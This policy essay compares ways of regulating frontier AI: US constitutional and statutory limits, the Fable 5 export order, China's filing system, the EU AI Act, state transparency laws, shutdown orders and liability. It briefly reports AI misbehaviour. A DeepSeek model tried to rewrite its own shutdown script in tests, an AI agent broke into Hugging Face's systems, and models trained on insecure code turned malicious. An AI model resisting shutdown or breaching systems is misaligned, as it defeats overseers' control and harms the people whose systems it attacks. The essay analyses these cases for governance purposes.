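Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law closely fits a compelling interest, and it usually loses. For content-neutral restrictions on speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit.

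Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, applies these legal tests to model licensing and finds it broadly workable. He advises legislators to assume that the First Amendment protects models. But safety tests mostly concern conduct, such as whether a model schemes against its users or can carry out an attack, so he thinks a court could well treat them as neutral. Tests on biological weapons are riskier for the government, because developers would probably have to filter particular text. He still expects the government to have a chance there, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without proof that an attack was imminent.

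Mark also raises a good objection to his own view: nobody can change one behaviour of a model without affecting others. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models sometimes became malicious in conversations on unrelated topics. A requirement aimed at hacking could similarly change a model's lawful answers about politics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, published the paper. It calls the paper a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise.

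An article on the legal site Lawfare makes the strongest opposing case. It argues that language models differ from models built to play Go or fold proteins, and that laws aimed at them should face strict scrutiny as regulation of "pure speech". If courts agreed, the choice of threshold would become a constitutional problem. A threshold of 10^26 operations fits poorly because it covers many harmless models and misses Heron Mini. A rule that required a licence only after tests had shown a dangerous ability would be easier to defend.

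The Supreme Court has not considered either view. Mark's seems more persuasive for a model like Heron, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers is taking an action, even if it also produces text. The Lawfare argument is stronger for a chatbot that only answers questions, and strongest against the tests for bias and misinformation that Salvador would require, because those tests would have officials judge opinions. Disclosure laws also raise First Amendment questions, since they compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case.

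### Why the statute has to be clear

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court now reads those powers narrowly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means, ending a forty-year-old rule that they should accept an agency's reasonable reading.

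Deciding which frontier models may go on sale is almost certainly important enough to need clear authorisation from Congress. Mark doubts that the Defense Production Act, the basis of President Biden's reporting rule, would be sufficient. The Act helps the government secure scarce supplies, whereas a licensing requirement would withhold a product that anyone can copy.

The MONITOR Act would solve this problem by explicitly creating the power, though *Loper Bright* would still affect how courts interpret the details. If Congress required a new licence after a "substantial modification" without defining the phrase, a judge could reject the agency's definition and decide that retraining Heron didn't count. Congress can prevent this by expressly authorising the agency to define the term, which *Loper Bright* allows.

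Writing rules also takes time. Mark describes a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. Together these can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rules or answer the comments. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline, such as the 180 days in the July FRONTIER Act. Skipping the White House reviews would also save time, and it would remove one of the president's chances to influence the criteria.

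### Can export law take a model off the market at home?

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on export law, which gives officials no general power over what Americans use within the United States, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had had reliable identity checks.

Lawyers also doubt that the order was valid for foreign users. According to the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence in a defined group of countries but restricted foreigners from all countries. For foreigners inside the United States, the order depended on a "release" of technology to them. Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, and the department had said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

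The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can use enough of a model's answers to train a copy of it. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak because people can also reconstruct source code from object code, though with difficulty, and the rules still don't count showing object code to a foreigner as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the government's authority plausible. He wrote that export law clearly covers the weights and might cover particular answers that help someone build a cyber weapon. He doubted that it covered all remote use, noting that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer made the government's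 best case, arguing that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners a dangerous ability, they can use their broad authority to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in America with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed that the order exceeded the export-control statute and that no export classification covered models running in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It called the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the suit, leaving the judge little to decide.

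Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the general statute that lets people challenge arbitrary agency action, so Legion had to show that officials had exceeded their legal authority. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could write the same exploit code would therefore have counted for less than in a case against an ordinary regulator.

### Friends, critics and content

Even a lawful licensing power could be abused. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but it worries about what a president could do with secret control over releases. He could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Before an election, he could give the Republican National Committee early access as a "trusted partner" and deny it to the Democratic National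 Committee. Officials could also privately require changes to what a model says, which the Center finds easy to imagine after Trump's executive order against "woke AI".

These cases are hypothetical, and the Center cites no evidence that any has happened. A secret demand about content would also be unlawful. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not use threats against companies to suppress speech the regulator dislikes. But a court can stop such a demand only if someone sues, and a developer that needs the same officials to approve its next model has good reason not to.

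Sexton, of the centrist group Third Way, worries about decisions that depend on a company's relationship with the White House. He considers GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5 and asks whether a phone call about a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. Under such a system, even a well-founded decision looks political, so customers can no longer take approval as a sign that a model is safe. Favouritism could also get a dangerous model approved.

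The evidence about the government's motive in June is mixed. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But David Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. If OpenAI would have agreed to such a request, Anthropic's refusal would explain the difference in treatment without any grudge.

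Two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive in its dispute with Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. MeriTalk reports that she found unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process, but left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a divided D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under a different statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

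Both cases concern what the government buys, where it has more freedom than it would over sales to the public. But the second shows how a statute can constrain such a decision. The head of the agency had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The agency had to give the company notice and a chance to respond, though in an emergency it could do so afterwards, and the company could go straight to the appeals court. Supporters of a licensing law can point to these steps as a model, while sceptics can reply that an official who wants revenge can follow them too.

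### Limit the power or refuse it?

The Center for American Progress, Sexton and Rozenshtein all conclude that Congress should write a statute with standards and a defined process. People who distrust the power itself oppose such a statute. Jeremy Howard warned in 2023 that control over models would give a few people dangerous power over everyone else, and careful procedure doesn't remove that danger. Later presidents would also inherit any statute, which would fix the legal weakness that left the June order open to challenge.

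The two camps differ mostly over what officials would do without a licensing law, and the events of June favour the first camp. Even *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, observes that saying there is no licensing requirement means nothing if officials can restrict uncleared models after release. Someone who fears abuse therefore has to compare a licence with the export controls officials already use, not with no control at all.

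However, a new statute would not repeal the old powers. If the MONITOR Act set deadlines and allowed appeals, a future commerce secretary could still avoid them by sending an export letter. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model's release, or attach the same protections to every other way. The Center asks for the second option, saying its safeguards should apply "regardless of the authority used". Opponents of licensing could support that requirement too.

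### Which safeguards would work?

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Inventing a standard for one company | Vague criteria fit any decision |
| Deadline | Refusing by never deciding | Officials can call an application incomplete |
| Written reasons | Acting on a grudge or a favour | Officials can write a respectable reason |
| Court review | Acting without evidence or authority | Slow, and judges often defer on national security |
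| Independent agency | Orders from the White House | The president may be able to dismiss its leaders |
| Expiry date | Keeping a restriction after the danger has passed | Officials can renew it |
| Congressional override | A restriction that most of Congress opposes | The president can veto the override |

Criteria and reasons are most useful together. If officials had published a limit on how often a model may comply with hacking requests, and had been required to report Fable 5's result beside those of its closest rivals, everyone could have seen whether they treated Anthropic differently. The comparison need not excuse a developer whose rivals' models are equally dangerous, because the proper response would be to restrict them all. Officials would have to keep some test details secret, but a judge could examine those in private.

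A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. Automatic approval would turn the licence into a mere notification rule. *Freedman* suggests a better option, making the agency ask a court for more time and explain why it needs it. A judge could grant three weeks to finish the hospital tests on Heron but refuse a third extension for tests that nobody had started.

Ordinary court review is too slow for this market. The D.C. Circuit took more than four months to decide Anthropic's case after hearing it, while the whole Fable 5 episode lasted 18 days. A licensing law could require a first ruling within, say, ten days, with a full hearing later. If the model is offered as a service, the judge could let it operate in the meantime under close monitoring. If the developer wants to release open weights, the judge would have to keep the restriction in place until the case ended, because a later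 ruling could not undo publication.

An independent agency would put some distance between the president and each decision. Congress has traditionally created this distance by giving commissioners fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has allowed President Trump to remove members of several such commissions, so legislators can't count on this protection. All three bills put the regulator inside the Commerce Department anyway, whose secretary the president can fire at will. Sexton thinks private verifiers could insulate decisions from politics, but he notes that under the July FRONTIER Act the secretary would still make the final decision.

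The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president may veto. Congress would therefore usually need two-thirds of each house to reverse a refusal to license a model if the president supported the refusal. An expiry date would avoid this difficulty. An emergency restriction could lapse after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it, so a president would need majorities in both houses to keep a critic's model off the market for longer. The same rule would be dangerous for open weights, since the restriction would lapse if Congress deadlocked, and Heron could then be released to everyone.

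## Could rules short of a licence do the same work?

China, the European Union and three American states already regulate the developers of advanced models, though none of them calls its system a licence. Other proposals would apply only after a model had become dangerous or hurt someone. Heron's developer planned to launch it on 1 June without knowing that it could attack hospitals. One way to judge these approaches is by what each could have done about Heron before that date.

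### Filing in China

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The rule dates from 2023 and covers generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, it applies to nearly every AI product open to the public and, by some accounts, a few sold only to businesses.

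The pseudonymous Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, worked out the steps from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The company first registers its algorithm, which is mostly a formality. It then submits a report on its own safety tests, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It gives provincial officials accounts so they can try the model before launch. If the officials dislike the model's answers, the company retrains it and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. A service that satisfies them gets a filing number. An app that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler registration.

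Scholars have disagreed about whether this filing requirement is a licence. Bit Wise quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' view that companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) agree with Sheehan in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and call filing a form of pre-market approval. For public services that seems right, because a company that hears nothing from the regulator is not allowed to launch. No company formally fails, however. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a rejected company adjusts its model and tries again. The regulator publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

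By 31 October 2026, companies in China had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Officials accepted 133 filings in September and October, or about two a day. At that rate, they accept as many services in ten days as there were likely to be new models trained with more than 10^26 operations in all of 2026. They can handle this many partly because checking a chatbot's answers takes much less skill than finding out whether a model can hack into a hospital's computers.

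Filing is also fairly quick. Beijing's city government said in February that the average filing time in the city had fallen to two months, as GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If Heron's developer, in the earlier example, had applied on 1 May and waited two months, it would have launched about a month late, compared with eleven weeks late under the licence. Some local governments pay companies to file. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

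### What the Chinese reviewers look for

A national standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks that companies should test for. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of it. The table shows how the standard groups the risks and the minimum number of test questions for each group.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
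|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as unfair competition | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

The first group begins with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and also includes terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. Hacking and biological weapons have no category of their own. A company needs at least 2,000 questions in all and chooses the subject of the remaining 870 itself. It passes if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. That threshold may be tolerable for insults but would be far too low for instructions on attacking a hospital.

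The standard also calls for at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by having its model avoid politics altogether.

Heron would probably have passed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) finds that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophic risks. It recommends that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks, and it interprets the standard's numerical pass marks as a sign that officials would be willing to set such limits. Companies would probably help to write them, since Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the current standard.

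The Chinese system is useful evidence for both sides of the American debate. It shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services each year before they launch while its companies stay close to the frontier. It also shows how easily the same procedure can serve censorship. An agency that can examine unreleased models and withhold approval could switch from testing whether they would help attack hospitals to testing for political disloyalty, mostly by changing its questions. American courts would be a much stronger check on those questions than any recourse a Chinese company has.

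Filing did not remove the need for later enforcement. The first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the official lists, so many products evidently remain outside even a strict filing requirement.

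### Open weights in China

The filing duty applies to services, and a laboratory can publish a model's weights without offering one, so the riskiest form of release has had the lightest regulation. Whoever then runs the model for the Chinese public probably has to file it, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a company that sells help with the process.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so officials must have considered the risks of the releases so far acceptable. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad and bring attention to startups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches the platforms they would need,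 but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

China's policy began to shift in the second half of 2026. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging three-tier plan under which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to register exports of them in the meantime. Technology that was already public through open-source release would be exempt. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and that the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models over the internet.

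On paper, this covers the weights but not the service, the reverse of the filing system. But a ministry spokesman said that open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as a company applied, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The same proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. A general-purpose model like Heron can do both. If officials applied those entries to it, rather than treating it as an ordinary open-source release, they could veto the release of its weights.

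*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, a model approved as an online service needs a separate internal approval before anyone can download it. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. People who download the weights get the model without the filters, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for an open release. The policy is sensible, but DeepSeek can change it at any time.

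### The EU AI Act

The EU gives officials strong powers over a model but does not require the developer to get their approval before releasing it. A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will use more than 10^25 operations to train a model. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

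A code of practice explains how to meet the law's requirements. Companies don't have to sign it, though most of the relevant ones have, and those that don't must show that they comply in some other way. Zhang and colleagues list the four dangers that the code requires every signatory to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before a model goes on the market, its developer must write a safety framework that defines tiers of capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models will reach that tier. If a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days.

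These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The package did not postpone the Commission's powers over models.

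The European Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail. It can also make a developer's promises binding and close the matter without finding a breach, as Lawfare explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This approach suits a field where the developer usually knows more about the model than the regulator does, though critics may find it too lenient.

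In Europe, Heron's developer could not have overlooked hacking entirely, because the code names it. The Commission would also have known about Heron for months before launch. That is a real improvement on most American law. But the developer would have chosen the tests and decided how much risk to accept. If it tested Heron without the software tools that make the model dangerous, it could have launched on 1 June in good faith. In 2026 the Commission could not have ordered anything until August, when the attacks on hospitals began. For a launch in 2027 it could step in earlier, but only if it already had grounds to suspect a breach or a serious risk.

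The Act covers more models than any American law. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Officials could use that power on Heron Mini, which would fall below every compute threshold in the American laws. In early December the enforcement powers were only four months old, so it was too early to tell whether the Commission would pull a popular model off the market.

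### California, New York and Illinois

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) emphasised transparency and evaluation by outsiders. California then passed a law requiring transparency, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
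|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |

The New York legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment reported in July 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The act also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for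 Business and Human Rights, 2026). California's legislators had also added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it. CSIS sees a pattern in which the strictest state proposals fail and those that resemble what companies already do become law.

In Illinois, the audit requirement survived a fierce lobbying campaign that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. But these auditors, like the yearly auditors in the July FRONTIER Act, check only whether a company has followed its own framework. Heron's developer would have passed the audit because it never promised to test for hospital attacks.

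None of the three laws would have kept Heron off the market. They would have given officials a document to read before launch and a report after the first attacks. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, while the EU could fine a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue up to $1.5 billion.

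Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have had the state's attorney general approve private, independent organisations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. A good certifier could have gone further than an Illinois auditor by asking whether Heron's framework covered the right dangers. But if the certifier also missed the danger to the hospitals, the certificate would have made it harder for them to sue. The legal defence would have given developers a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

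### Orders to shut a model down

The AI Kill Switch Act would back the Department of Homeland Security's emergency shutdown orders with fines. Roll Call reports that a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to keep a working off switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for disobeying would be roughly 15% of daily revenue. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the Act covers.

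A shutdown order, like any emergency order, would have come too late to stop Heron's launch, but it could deal with a model that escapes during testing, which a release licence would not cover. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to combine OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released. A shutdown order could have stopped it only if someone had told officials during the attack, so the power depends on fast incident reporting. A shutdown requirement may also be hard to pass. SB 1047 had one, but CSIS found none in the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

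### Liability and insurance

Under liability rules, the developer decides whether to release a model but must pay for the harm it causes. Suppose Heron has a 1 in 20 chance of enabling an attack that costs hospitals $2 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected loss is $100 million. If the developer expects courts to charge it for the whole loss, it will buy the safeguard without an official telling it to. It will also look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, which is the main advantage of this approach.

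The incentive is almost absent for a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the developer is worth $5 billion and Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, and it will not spend $50 million to avoid that loss.

Compulsory insurance would give the developer more reason to buy the safeguard. If the law required $20 billion of cover, an insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $20 million, and it might offer a discount for the safeguard. The developer would then have about $25 million at stake, only half the safeguard's price. Cover would have to reach about $45 billion before the safeguard paid for itself. Insurers would also have to set premiums with almost no past claims to base them on.

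In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the money. This depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe, and there would be none if the first misuse of a model helped someone start an epidemic.

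Nuclear power suggests how liability and licensing can work together. American reactor owners need a licence, and since 1957 federal law has also required them to carry insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, they contribute to a shared fund.

### Are the lighter rules enough?

AEI argues that mandatory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Officials can hold a company to the commitments in its published framework, and legislators can add duties as they learn which ones work. Light rules also don't delay harmless models. Supporters can add that the duties reinforce one another, because officials can use incident reports to decide when to order a shutdown, and a victim's lawyers can use a published framework as evidence of what the company knew.

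The usual reply is that developers still set their own standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does almost nothing about a risk it considers unimportant, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Competition encourages companies to weaken their standards. A sponsor of the RAISE Act argued in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that when rivals skip safety steps and launch first, a "race to market punishes" more careful companies "for being reasonable".

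This is a strong objection to SB 53, but it doesn't follow that the country needs a licence. Legislators could write minimum standards into a disclosure law, have independent auditors check them and fine companies that fall short, without making anyone wait for approval. The EU has adopted part of this approach. A licence would add only the wait, so the case for one depends on harms that would be done before a fine or a recall could help.

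The United States has little experience so far with rules short of a licence. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither the law nor the company's safety framework prevented the attack. California sued OpenAI about four months later, on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, other developers will have a reason to secure their test environments. Suing after the fact may be adequate for a break-in at one company, which can repair its computers and claim damages, but a lawsuit four months later is far too late for harms that nobody can undo.
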